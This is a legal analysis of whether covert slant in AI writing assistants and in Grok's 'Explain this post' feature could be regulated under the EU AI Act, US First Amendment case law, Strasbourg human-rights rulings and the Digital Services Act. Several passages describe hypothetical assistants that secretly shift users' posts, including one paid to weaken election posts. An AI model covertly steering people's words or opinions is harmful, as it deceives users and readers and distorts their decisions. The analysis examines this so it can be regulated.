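The word "RATS" was hard to see during the broadcast, but anyone with a recording could prove it was there by pausing at the right frame. Slant from an AI editing tool is harder to prove. Every word of an edited post is visible, so an inspector looking for a hidden stimulus would find nothing, and no single post proves that the tool is slanted.

The remedy also differs, because a station can cut one subliminal frame and leave the rest of a commercial unchanged, while a company that wants to remove slant has to change what its AI tool writes.

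Readers of a slanted post can disagree with what they read, a defence that viewers of a flashed word lack. This is a good reason to regulate visible slant less strictly. But the defence is limited, because readers who dispute the argument may still be wrong about whose enthusiasm the post expresses.

### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems in the EU, including those unrelated to broadcasting or advertising. The European Commission's 2021 draft resembled the older bans. It covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour, and only physical or psychological harm. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) objected that this did not match the common understanding of manipulation as covertly exploiting any kind of vulnerability for one's own ends.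 In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and to cover systems that distort behaviour even if no one intends them to.

The final ban applies only if a system meets every element. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets each element, but they do not bind the courts.

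For the ban to apply, a system must first use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The act defines none of these terms, and scholars have criticised the word "subliminal". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites a 2023 article calling for a practical definition. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) compared a narrow definition, under which people must be unaware of the stimulus itself, with a broader one. It preferred the broader definition because AI systems could influence people in worrying ways that the narrow one would miss.

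The Commission also took a broad view in its guidelines, under which a technique can be subliminal if people are unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effect on their decisions or opinions. Most of the examples are flashed images and faint sounds, but one is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. AI editing could meet this definition, since writers in the experiments saw every suggestion but didn't notice the effect on their views. So could an AI system that picks a catchy headline, because few readers know how a headline influences them. Because the definition is so broad, the ban's other elements have to separate manipulation from ordinary influence.

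Purposefully manipulative techniques are those that by design or "objectively" aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, often by exploiting cognitive biases. Despite the word "purposefully", the European Commission's guidelines don't require that any human intend the manipulation. A system might learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulative answers earned good ratings. But manipulation that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Unintended slant could fit either description, and the guidelines don't include a way to tell learned manipulation from incidental manipulation.

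Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. Ordinary hallucinations usually don't count as deceptive if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The Commission is stricter when a company intends the system for sensitive settings, including elections, or deploys it there.

The technique must then have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. A minor influence is not enough, though the Commission counts effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. Authorities can ask whether the system is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects, a test from EU consumer law. They do not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. Under that consumer law, the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation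 distorts people's decisions, which matters for a system that slants its answers by choosing which facts to include.

Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. By that standard, hardly anyone who uses a writing assistant is well informed.

For the ban to apply, people must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The decision is harder to identify in a case of slant. Publishing a post and voting are decisions, but coming to like nuclear energy a little more is not clearly one.

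Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types. Harm to society can add to these, but the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they are especially vulnerable. A therapeutic chatbot that used subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking would be lawful, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

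The guidelines exclude ordinary persuasion from the ban. A system that persuades lawfully gives people accurate information, is open about its objectives and how it works, and lets them judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Advertising is not manipulative by nature, and people can agree to subliminal techniques, for example to learn a language faster. Slanted editing is hard to classify under these rules. Users don't know about the slant, so the company is not being open with them, but the edited text may contain only ordinary arguments.

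### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban faces the highest fines in the AI Act, up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The European Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the penalties are so severe. A narrow reading makes it harder to argue that slant causes the kind of harm the ban requires.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce the ban. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to choose them, so the authorities have had little time to build cases. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, but the authorities' power to investigate on their own initiative matters more for slant. If a case affects several countries, the Commission can end up deciding whether the system is illegal.

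### Three cases

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant in Europe and has secretly set it to argue against standardised testing, much like the assistants in the autocomplete experiments. (The experiments would be exempt, because the act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research.) The assistant probably meets the first element, since the company designed the influence and users don't notice it. It is debatable whether the distortion is material. An average shift of half a point on a five-point scale is not trivial, but many people would still hold much the same view.

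The case fails on the requirement of significant harm, because someone who ends up rather more hostile to standardised tests has not lost money or become ill. The ban might apply to an assistant that nudged people writing about their own illness toward abandoning treatment, since that could well endanger their health. The case against an ordinary "improve" button with an unintended slant would fail at an earlier requirement, because a shift of a few hundredths on each post is hardly a material distortion, and the developer could call it incidental.

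X itself chose the guideline that tilted Grok's answers on abortion when users pressed the "Explain this post" button, so the tilt is hard to dismiss as an accident. X could reply that it was persuading openly because it had published the prompt, but an authority could point to the court's ruling that even accurate information can mislead.

Even if the authority won that argument, it would struggle with the next element, which requires a plausible link between the explanations and a decision. The authority need not prove that a particular reader acted differently, but a lean in Grok's claims doesn't establish the link by itself, and the audit measured only what Grok wrote, not its effect on readers. Harm would also be hard to show if readers only came away with a different opinion of abortion law. The ban would be more likely to apply if the explanations misled readers about the safety of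 a medical procedure and some were likely to delay care as a result.

The strongest of the three cases involves payment before an election. Suppose supporters of Rivera, one of the two invented candidates for governor, pay a writing assistant's maker to weaken posts in favour of her opponent, Holt, during the last two weeks of the campaign, without the knowledge of the writers or their readers. The payment is good evidence of a purposeful technique and of an aim to change votes. A vote for Rivera that would otherwise have gone to Holt is plainly the kind of decision the act covers. Since an aim is enough under the act, the authority would not have to show that the edits had succeeded. It would have to show that they were capable of impairing voters' judgement, which could be difficult if they made each post only slightly less warm.

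The remaining question is whether a voter misled in this way suffers significant harm. The Commission names elections as a setting where serious harm is likely, and notes in its guidelines that the act aims to protect democracy. A court could use that to find significant harm, especially if the assistant had millions of users. But the voter has suffered none of the main types of harm the Commission lists, and damage to democracy is supposed to add to individual harm, not replace it. Under the narrow reading the Commission recommends, this case would probably fail too. The EU's separate rules on political advertising require disclosure without proof of harm, so they look like an easier way to deal with a secret payment.

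## What the First Amendment allows

American courts would test any rule against AI slant under the First Amendment. Supporters of a balance duty have one major precedent, *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), in which the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine. The Court has since declined to extend *Red Lion*'s reasoning to newspapers, cable television or the internet.

### The right of reply on radio and in print

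On 27 November 1964, the Pennsylvania radio station WGCB carried a 15-minute broadcast in which Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook. Hargis said that Cook had lost a newspaper job after falsely accusing city officials, then written for a magazine with communist links, and had written a book to "smear and destroy Barry Goldwater". Cook demanded free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time whether or not he would pay.

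Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, upheld the order because the government has to license a few people and keep everyone else off the air to stop stations on the same frequency from drowning each other out. If 100 people want licences for ten frequencies, White reasoned, the ten who get them have no better constitutional claim than the 90 who don't. The government could have made them share each frequency by the day or the week. Requiring an occasional reply was a milder form of sharing, and it served viewers and listeners, whose rights the Court called "paramount". The broadcasters predicted that stations would drop controversial subjects. The justices thought this "at best speculative", but left open the possibility of reconsidering if experience proved the broadcasters right.

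Newspapers fared much better in the Supreme Court's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). Pat Tornillo, who ran a teachers' union, was a candidate for the Florida legislature in 1972 when the *Miami Herald* published two editorials against him, partly over an illegal strike he had led. A 1913 Florida law entitled a candidate attacked by a newspaper to a free reply of equal length and prominence and made it a crime to refuse, but the *Herald* refused to print Tornillo's replies.

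Tornillo's side argued that newspapers had become almost as closed as radio. Most large cities had lost their competing papers, and syndicated columns had produced a "homogeneity of editorial opinion". The justices accepted that this argument might have some merit but unanimously struck down the right-of-reply law. They reasoned that because printing a compulsory reply costs money and takes up space, editors might decide that "the safe course is to avoid controversy". Five years earlier, the Court had dismissed a similar prediction about radio. The justices said the law would have been unconstitutional even if replies cost newspapers nothing, because it interfered with editors' choices about what to print. Justice White agreed and added that officials may not dictate a newspaper's news columns "or the slant of its editorials".

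So a right of reply was justified by a shortage of frequencies but not by a shortage of competitors. AI writing assistants are closer to the newspapers. The nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested were also somewhat homogeneous, since they mostly leaned the same way, but nothing physical prevents another company from offering a rival.

### How the Court confined *Red Lion*

In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Court struck down a law that barred public stations receiving federal grants from broadcasting editorials. The Court noted that critics considered the scarcity argument obsolete, but said it would not revisit that argument without a signal from Congress or the FCC. It also said it would have to reconsider *Red Lion* if the FCC showed that the fairness doctrine reduced speech. The FCC reached that conclusion a year later and then repealed the doctrine, so the Court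 never had to decide whether *Red Lion* should stand.

*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) concerned a federal law that made cable companies carry local television stations. The Court refused to apply the broadcasting standard because cable had no comparable shortage of channels. It applied intermediate review because the law did not depend on what the stations said. In 1997 it upheld the law as a way to preserve local broadcasting. That same year, the Court declined to treat the internet as a scarce medium in *Reno v. ACLU*.

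The most relevant decision for AI is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* of 2024. Texas had barred the largest social networks from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had passed a similar law. Texas officials believed the networks were biased against conservatives. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only the best-known feeds, not everything the laws covered. They also gave those courts firm guidance that selecting, ranking and labelling other people's posts is expression, and that it is "no job for government" to "un-bias" speech it considers biased. The opinion's review of earlier cases on compelled access starts with *Tornillo* and omits *Red Lion*.

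Five justices supported the whole opinion and a sixth joined most of its general principles. According to National Review, Justice Samuel Alito complained that the majority had filled the opinion with "nonbinding dicta", remarks that the outcome did not require. Lower courts are unlikely to ignore these remarks, since the majority wrote them to keep one court from repeating its errors. The Supreme Court left open whether carrying private messages involves enough editorial choice to count as expression, though it suggested that it might not. It also did not address feeds that only give users more of whatever they click on.

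No later ruling has revived the broadcasting approach for online services. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (August 2026) describes two recent Supreme Court cases on state regulation of online platforms, *Moody* and a 2025 case about age checks. Neither was about AI-written text. The FCC has asked for comments on whether the equal time rule for broadcasters is constitutional. In *Red Lion*, the justices considered that rule and the right to answer a personal attack the same in principle, so a decision against equal time would also weaken that precedent.

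### Whose speech is AI output?

A developer can use these precedents directly only if its model's output is its own protected speech. A court first faced the question of whether such output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss Garcia's claims on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had compared its chatbot to video games and social media without explaining why the comparison held. The parties later settled before the court decided the question.

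Conway relied on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked in *Moody*. If a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts with a particular view, the algorithm carries out a human decision. If the owners instead tell an AI model to remove whatever is "hateful", has any person made the choice? In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) lists two other courts that have used Barrett's opinion and argues that all three were wrong to do so.

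Barthold makes two arguments for protecting AI output. The first is based on the rights of readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The readers' right to receive the material was enough to decide the case, and Barthold thinks that right applies equally to text that no human wrote. The second argument is that developers are editors, because they choose the training data, the aims of training and the limits on what a model will say. They can't foresee each answer, but Jackson Pollock couldn't foresee where each drop of paint would land either. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis in 2024, critics blamed Google for the pictures' message, and Google changed the system.

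Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that courts don't need to find a human speaker to protect AI output. Courts already protect corporate and anonymous speech, and even wordless acts such as burning a flag, so it would be strange to deny protection to actual words. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, also opposes government discrimination between viewpoints in AI output, but holds that the rights belong to human speakers and readers, not to the machine. Sunstein adds that unprotected speech, such as false advertising, stays unprotected when AI produces it.

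Others would give chatbots less protection. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Government (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*) that chatbot output might be speech and still fall outside the First Amendment, as some harmful speech already does. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Releases New Report on AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that a chatbot is a service responding to one person, not a modern public square, so legislatures may impose measures such as age checks and transparency requirements. This argument is more persuasive for transparency requirements than for control over the answers, because private conversations can also carry political ideas.

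The public's right to receive information seems the strongest ground for protecting AI output, because it doesn't depend on deciding who the speaker is. Leaving that output unprotected would also give officials a great deal of power. The free speech group FIRE warns that they could order a model to produce the answers they wanted.

### When the tool rewrites the user's own words

Most of this debate concerns chatbots that answer questions. An editing tool starts with something a person has already written, and the finished post is that person's speech no matter which words the software suggested. The government could not ban a post because AI had polished it, just as it could not ban one because a friend had. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* compares AI to the printing press and the camera, and the comparison fits an editing tool especially well. A ruling that AI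 text is not speech could hurt writers who use such a tool. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* points out that journalists might lose protection for their AI-assisted drafts and even for what they typed into the tool.

The First Amendment restrains only government, so the writer has no constitutional claim against the company that changed the post. But the writer's interest in the post weakens the company's claim to be an editor. The *Miami Herald* edited a publication that readers understood to be its own, whereas a writing assistant helps people say what they mean under their own names. The Supreme Court has held that law schools are not speaking when they host military recruiters, and a court could similarly decide that a company is not expressing its own views when it tidies a customer's prose.

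A company could reply that choosing words for someone else is still expression, as it is for a speechwriter. It would have more trouble using that argument to defend a slant. If it told a court that turning users' posts against atheism was its editorial position, it could hardly keep telling customers that the tool preserved their meaning. If the slant was unintended, the company would also have to explain how a shift that nobody chose, and that persisted despite instructions to keep the writer's meaning, expressed anyone's opinion. Barthold would answer that choosing the training data is enough. Courts haven't settled this.

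X's "Explain this post" feature has a better claim to protection, because Grok comments on a post without changing it. In *Moody* the justices described the panels YouTube uses to give "context" on disputed topics, and treated such labelling as part of a platform's expression. X's guideline about challenging mainstream narratives looks like the same kind of choice, since people made it and wrote it in plain English. This is awkward for legislators, because a company could use the best evidence that it designed a slant as its own best evidence that it was exercising editorial judgement.

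### Hidden manipulation as a reason to regulate

Legislators might say they are protecting people from covert influence, not balancing debate. The federal government made this argument in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it defended a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner gave up control of the American service. It argued that China could collect data on Americans and secretly manipulate what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, relying on the concern about data collection.

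Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch drew attention to the Court's refusal to endorse preventing covert manipulation as a justification for the TikTok law. Gorsuch worried that what one person calls covert manipulation another may call editorial discretion, since editors seldom explain all their choices. This objection is stronger for an American AI company, which has its own First Amendment rights and no hostile government behind it. The law firm Benesch's *Supreme Court 2025* (2026) finds the Court more open to internet regulation after its rulings on TikTok and age checks, but the Court upheld both laws for reasons unrelated to correcting anyone's opinions.

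The justices left open whether hidden manipulation could ever justify a law. A law would be more likely to survive a challenge if it aimed to stop companies from misleading customers about a product, which governments have long had the power to do. The legislature could then defend it by showing that users expected the tool to keep their meaning and that the tool changed it. Protecting public opinion from manipulation is a much broader aim, and it would be hard to distinguish from disliking the opinions that result.

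### What the government can make a company disclose

Compelled disclosure has its own line of cases. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose those costs in his ads. The case established a lenient standard for laws that require businesses to make factual, uncontroversial statements about their own goods or services.

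The Court showed the limits of that standard in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but it advertised the state's services, not the centres' own, and abortion was a controversial subject. The Court found the requirement probably unconstitutional.

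*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer parallel to AI regulation. California required social networks to report their terms of service and to explain whether and how they defined and handled categories such as "hate speech", "disinformation" and "harassment". The Congressional Research Service explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated the reports on those categories as non-commercial speech. A company that says how it defines hate speech is expressing an opinion on a contested matter. The court applied strict review and found that the requirement would probably fail.

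Other appeals courts have been more lenient toward laws that only require platforms to disclose their existing policies. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reasoned that moderation policies may be controversial but "the fact that they are what they are is not". The Eleventh Circuit accepted a Florida requirement to publish moderation standards. It objected to the same law's demand for a detailed explanation each time a platform removed a post, because platforms remove millions of posts a day and faced huge damages for inadequate explanations. The Supreme Court later set that decision aside for unrelated reasons, but said it saw the First Amendment issues in much the same way.

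These cases don't define commercial speech consistently. According to the Congressional Research Service, one court looked at the message the state wanted to add, another at the web page where it would appear, and a third at the transaction between the platform and its users. Courts could therefore review a notice about a writing assistant leniently in one part of the country and strictly in another.

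### A balance mandate

Courts would very likely apply strict review to a law that required writing assistants to treat both sides alike on a list of contested topics and set a limit on directional bias. This is because officials would pick the topics and enforce the law by checking which way the edited posts leaned. Lyons lists laws that impose viewpoint neutrality among those that courts would probably strike down.

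Opponents of a limit on directional bias would rely on *Moody*, since such a limit is almost by definition an order to "un-bias" output. *Moody* also rules out the government's most obvious justification. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* says that improving the marketplace of ideas is not a legitimate reason to force a speaker to present unwanted views. Opponents could add that a company might comply by refusing to edit political posts, the kind of retreat the justices feared in *Tornillo*.

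The best defence of the law is that it would only stop the company from pushing its customers' own speech in one direction. It would not make the company carry anyone's reply, and readers do not take a customer's post for the company's opinion. A court that accepted this might treat editing as a service and apply intermediate scrutiny, but it would still ask what interest the government has in the average position of everyone's posts.

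A duty of fidelity would fare better on that question. It would apply to every post the same way, whatever its topic, and would aim to give writers what they asked for. Officials would still have to read the posts to compare each edit with its original. But the Congressional Research Service notes that a law that examines content only to draw neutral lines does not necessarily trigger strict review. So a fidelity rule has a realistic chance of intermediate review, while a balance mandate has little. For Grok's explanations, where there is no customer's text to preserve, a mandate would probably fail even if courts accepted one for editing.

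### Disclosure of payment

The safest of the four designs requires an assistant to tell its user when a sponsor has paid to influence its suggestions. Whether a sponsor has paid is a fact about the company's own service, so the *Zauderer* standard should apply to an ordinary commercial sponsor. The burden is also small if the law requires only a short notice, not an explanation of how each suggestion was produced.

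If the sponsor is a pressure group and the suggestions concern gun control, a company could argue that the rule regulates more than commercial speech. A court would see political speech if it focused on the suggestions, but a product with an undisclosed conflict of interest if it focused on the contract between the user and the company. The government could also point to *Citizens United* (2010), which upheld sponsor disclosure for election broadcasts even as it struck down limits on corporate political spending. The rule would therefore have a good chance of surviving a tougher standard as well.

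Requiring disclosure to readers is legally riskier, because a label that had to stay on the finished post would attach a message to the political speech of a private person who may not have been paid. The government's best argument is that readers are the people the sponsor is trying to persuade. The writer could answer that the state may not make her cast doubt on her own sincerity. Courts would probably apply strict review, at least to political posts, and would ask why the law did not instead require the assistant to keep paid suggestions out of the text unless the writer chose them.

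### Disclosure of steering aims

The level of review would depend on how the law described a steering aim. A law that only required companies to publish their system prompts would have a fair chance under *Zauderer*, because companies would disclose existing text without having to give an opinion about it. The Second Circuit's reasoning fits such a law well, because the wording of X's guideline about mainstream narratives is a fact even if the guideline is contentious. X has published the guideline voluntarily, so the practical burden can't be very great, although a company with secret prompts would object that competitors could copy them.

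If companies instead had to declare any "ideological" aim, *X Corp. v. Bonta* would be the closer precedent. A company would have to decide what counts as ideology and describe its own choices in those terms. Two honest developers could give their models the same instruction and disagree about whether it was ideological. Courts in the Ninth Circuit would probably apply strict review. The government would answer that it was preventing deception, and that a company has no right to advertise accuracy while secretly pursuing something else. That argument is strong against a particular false promise, but weaker as support for a general duty on companies to disclose their aims, because many of the companies covered will have made no such promise.

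The size of the notice also matters. The FTC's proposal calls for more persistent warnings as a company's aims depart further from what users expect. Courts have found even factual notices unduly burdensome when they drown out the company's own message, and a banner above every answer could do that.

### Mandatory testing with published results

A testing law could require a company to run a standard set of posts through its assistant and publish the average shift. The company might have to report, for example, that "in a test of 1,000 posts on nuclear energy, edits moved the average position by +0.04 toward support". The government would ask for *Zauderer* review because this statement describes the company's own product and is literally true if the company followed the method. The government could also argue that testing each new version takes far less work than explaining millions of individual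 decisions.

The company would challenge the choices behind the number, because an official would have selected nuclear energy as a topic, the test posts and the scoring method. It would argue that publishing a "bias" score means accepting the government's view of what an unbiased edit looks like. In *X Corp.* the court objected to categories the state had chosen, and in another case the same court rejected a California requirement that businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Those laws required companies to make judgements, whereas a test result needs only arithmetic once the method is fixed. Still, if the topics were all one party's favourite grievances, the company would have good evidence that the law's purpose was political.

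The wording of the disclosure could decide the case. A report of "directional bias" on a scale that readers don't understand might mislead them, and a misleading statement is not purely factual. The law would have a better chance of surviving if it required a plain description of the shift, with the method and margin of error, and let the company add its own explanation. It should not require the company to say whether the result is acceptable. Courts could then apply the lenient standard, though a judge who saw the disclosure as a forced admission of political bias would apply strict review.

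The government could avoid most of this dispute by testing the product and publishing the results itself, because the company would not have to say anything. A federal trial court blocked a Colorado requirement for health warnings on social media partly because the state could have given minors the information directly. An AI company could make the same objection to a compulsory report. A public tester would need access to the product and perhaps to its hidden instructions, and the company might challenge a demand for that access. But the published results would be the government's own speech, and the company could dispute them publicly.

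## What European law requires and permits

European rights law leaves governments more room than the First Amendment does to require balance or limit paid influence. Its main text is the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries. People who think a government has violated it can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression in similar terms and limits what laws the EU can pass.

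### How the Strasbourg court tests a restriction

Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information. It also allows states to license broadcasters, and it lists aims that can justify a restriction, such as protecting the rights of others.

A government that restricts speech must show that it acted under a law clear enough for people to foresee its effects and that it pursued one of the listed aims. It must also show that the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it meets a "pressing social need", is justified by relevant and sufficient reasons, and is proportionate to its aim. National authorities have some latitude in judging necessity, which the court calls their margin of appreciation, but it is usually small when they restrict political speech.

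The court applied this test to a balance duty in *NIT v. Moldova* (2022). Moldovan law required broadcasters to give political parties balanced airtime. In 2012 the country's broadcasting council monitored the main news bulletin of the channel NIT for five days, timing the coverage of each side and recording whether it was favourable. Coverage of the Communist party was positive or neutral, while coverage of the governing alliance was mostly negative. In the bulletins, the channel called the alliance's leaders "bandits", compared one to Hitler, and gave them no chance to answer. The council had already imposed a warning, a ban on advertising, a fine and a suspension, and it now revoked the channel's licence.

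The court found no violation of Article 10. According to the judgment (reproduced on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu), the case was a conflict between the broadcaster's editorial freedom and the public's interest in hearing a range of political views. States must secure pluralism in broadcasting, so they have more discretion in how they do it than they normally have over political speech. That discretion narrows as the interference with editorial freedom becomes more serious, so the court looked closely at the loss of the licence.

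Balance duties are common in Europe. The court's researchers surveyed 34 countries and found that all but one had a public broadcaster with a duty of political pluralism. Twenty states or regional jurisdictions also imposed such a duty on private broadcasters, and 15 did not. Penalties for breaking this duty were rare, much as they were under the fairness doctrine.

The court took a similar view of political advertising, though by a much narrower margin. The campaign group Animal Defenders International wanted to show a television advertisement in which a girl played a caged primate. Britain bans political advertising on television and radio, including any advertisement from a mainly political organisation. According to the summary *Animal Defenders International v The United Kingdom*, the ban aims to keep broadcasting impartial and stop powerful groups from buying influence through airtime.

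In 2013 the court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. Sussex Media Law's *ECtHR Dismisses Animal Defenders “Political Advertising” Art.10 application* (2013) reports that the majority gave considerable weight to Parliament and the British courts having examined the ban and thought it necessary. The majority also noted that European countries had not agreed on how to regulate such advertising. O Fathaigh (2013) considers the ruling a substantial departure from the court's earlier decisions. In 2001 and 2008 the court had ruled unanimously against Swiss and Norwegian restrictions on political advertising, so the 2013 ruling is a less secure precedent than *NIT*.

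### Why Europe and America reach different results

If a shortage of frequencies did not justify Moldova's rule, an American court would probably apply strict review, because officials enforced the rule by judging the content of news bulletins. It would also doubt the rule's aim, since the Supreme Court said in *Moody* that correcting biased speech is not the government's job. The Strasbourg court accepts that aim because it treats balanced coverage as the audience's right, so the dispute there is mainly about whether the government went too far. *Red Lion* also put the audience's rights first, but American courts have confined that reasoning to broadcasting.

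The Strasbourg rulings are about broadcasting too. In *NIT*, the judges noted that Moldova had very few national frequencies at the time, and that television affects people more immediately and powerfully than print. Some of the judges complained in a dissent, reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, that the court had ignored how much digital media had changed broadcasting. A government could not use scarce frequencies or the power of television to justify imposing a balance duty on writing assistants.

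A regulator that limited directional bias in AI could argue that its rule was much milder than Moldova's. The limit would not take anyone off the air, stop a user from publishing a one-sided post or interfere with the user's own opinion, whereas the Moldovan rule changed what a channel could broadcast. The court saw no reason to question the Moldovan council's method of timing and classifying coverage, and measuring the average shift across thousands of edits applies the same idea more precisely. The council also published its monitoring reports, heard the broadcasters' comments and gave reasons that they could challenge in court. A regulator of AI slant would need similar safeguards.

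A balance duty for AI editing therefore has a realistic chance of being upheld in Strasbourg. A ban on secretly paid political slant probably has a better chance, because the court accepted in *Animal Defenders* that governments may stop powerful groups from buying influence. But governments don't have to pass either law. Whether AI companies already have relevant duties depends mostly on EU legislation.

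### Is slanted editing a systemic risk?

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that it is "still legal" in the EU for AI models to bias how users express and interpret opinions. They examine the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. For each relevant provision, they give a separate reason why it is unlikely to apply.

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and LinkedIn. Under Article 34, providers of these services must assess their systemic risks every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks.

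Systemic risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues think slanted editing could have such effects, but that nobody has yet established the causal link. They add that a biased text need not be false or misleading, so it doesn't seem to qualify as misinformation or disinformation. They conclude that it is unclear whether judges would treat the slant as a systemic risk.

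The best answer to this argument is that Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a platform doesn't have to wait for proof that its editing tool has changed public opinion before it assesses the risk. The text doesn't have to be false either. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on AI transparency describe the risk as negative effects on democratic processes, civic discourse and elections, "including through disinformation", which implies that there are other ways to cause the harm. A tool that redrafts millions of posts about abortion and usually moves them in one direction could foreseeably affect civic discourse even if every sentence is true.

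This reading makes a convincing case that X or LinkedIn should test such a tool and report the results, but a weaker case that they must remove every slant. An effect on civic discourse has to be negative to count, and a small change in average opinion is not obviously harmful. A platform that found a shift of 0.01 on nuclear energy could reasonably decide to do nothing.

The Commission has already treated an AI feature as part of a platform's risk assessment. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people. If X has to assess the risk of such images, the same duty probably covers its "Explain this post" button, although a slant in explanations of posts about abortion is a much less clear harm.

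Researchers could use Article 40 to get some of the missing evidence. They could ask a platform for drafts and edited versions, with names removed, and compare them as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with old Twitter posts. They would not first have to prove that the risk exists, because the article also covers research to detect risks. But access to private drafts would raise serious privacy problems, and the platform may not have kept them.

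The DSA would leave out many writing tools. A word processor or an ordinary email program doesn't distribute its users' texts to the public, so it is not an online platform, however many people use its assistant.

### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The AI Act applies to AI systems and models wherever a company offers them, so it can cover assistants that the DSA does not. It entered into force in August 2024, although Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as not yet in force. Its duties take effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed some of them. The National Law Review reported that the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028, with the earlier date applying to the election systems listed in Annex III.

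| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Documentation and systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Disclosure of AI-generated text (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of systems already on the market (Article 50) | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk election systems (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |

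Article 53 covers developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. They must document how they trained and tested a model and what their evaluations found, and tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether these duties include testing for slant in edited texts. The act does ask developers to document any methods they used to detect identifiable biases in their training data, but this does not require them to test how the finished model edits. Developers must give the full documentation to regulators on request, but do not have to publish it.

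Article 55 places further duties on developers of the most powerful models. They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Tsirtsis and colleagues think slanted editing is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, because the act's examples are illegal, false or discriminatory content and disinformation.

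However, the act's definition is broader than those examples and includes reasonably foreseeable harm to "society as a whole". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. This risk covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, especially when they can't reasonably detect the influence. Grok's developer, xAI, signed the chapter that contains it.

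The code gives the Commission a reason to ask developers whether a model could secretly slant people's writing. But the word "strategic" fits slant that someone designed or paid for much better than slant that nobody chose. Article 55 would also not cover the small models in the editing tests, such as Gemma 3 12B, because their training used far less computing power than the threshold.

### Systems intended to influence elections

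The high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act include those intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. A company that offers such a system will have to manage its risks, test its data for bias, keep technical records and enable human oversight.

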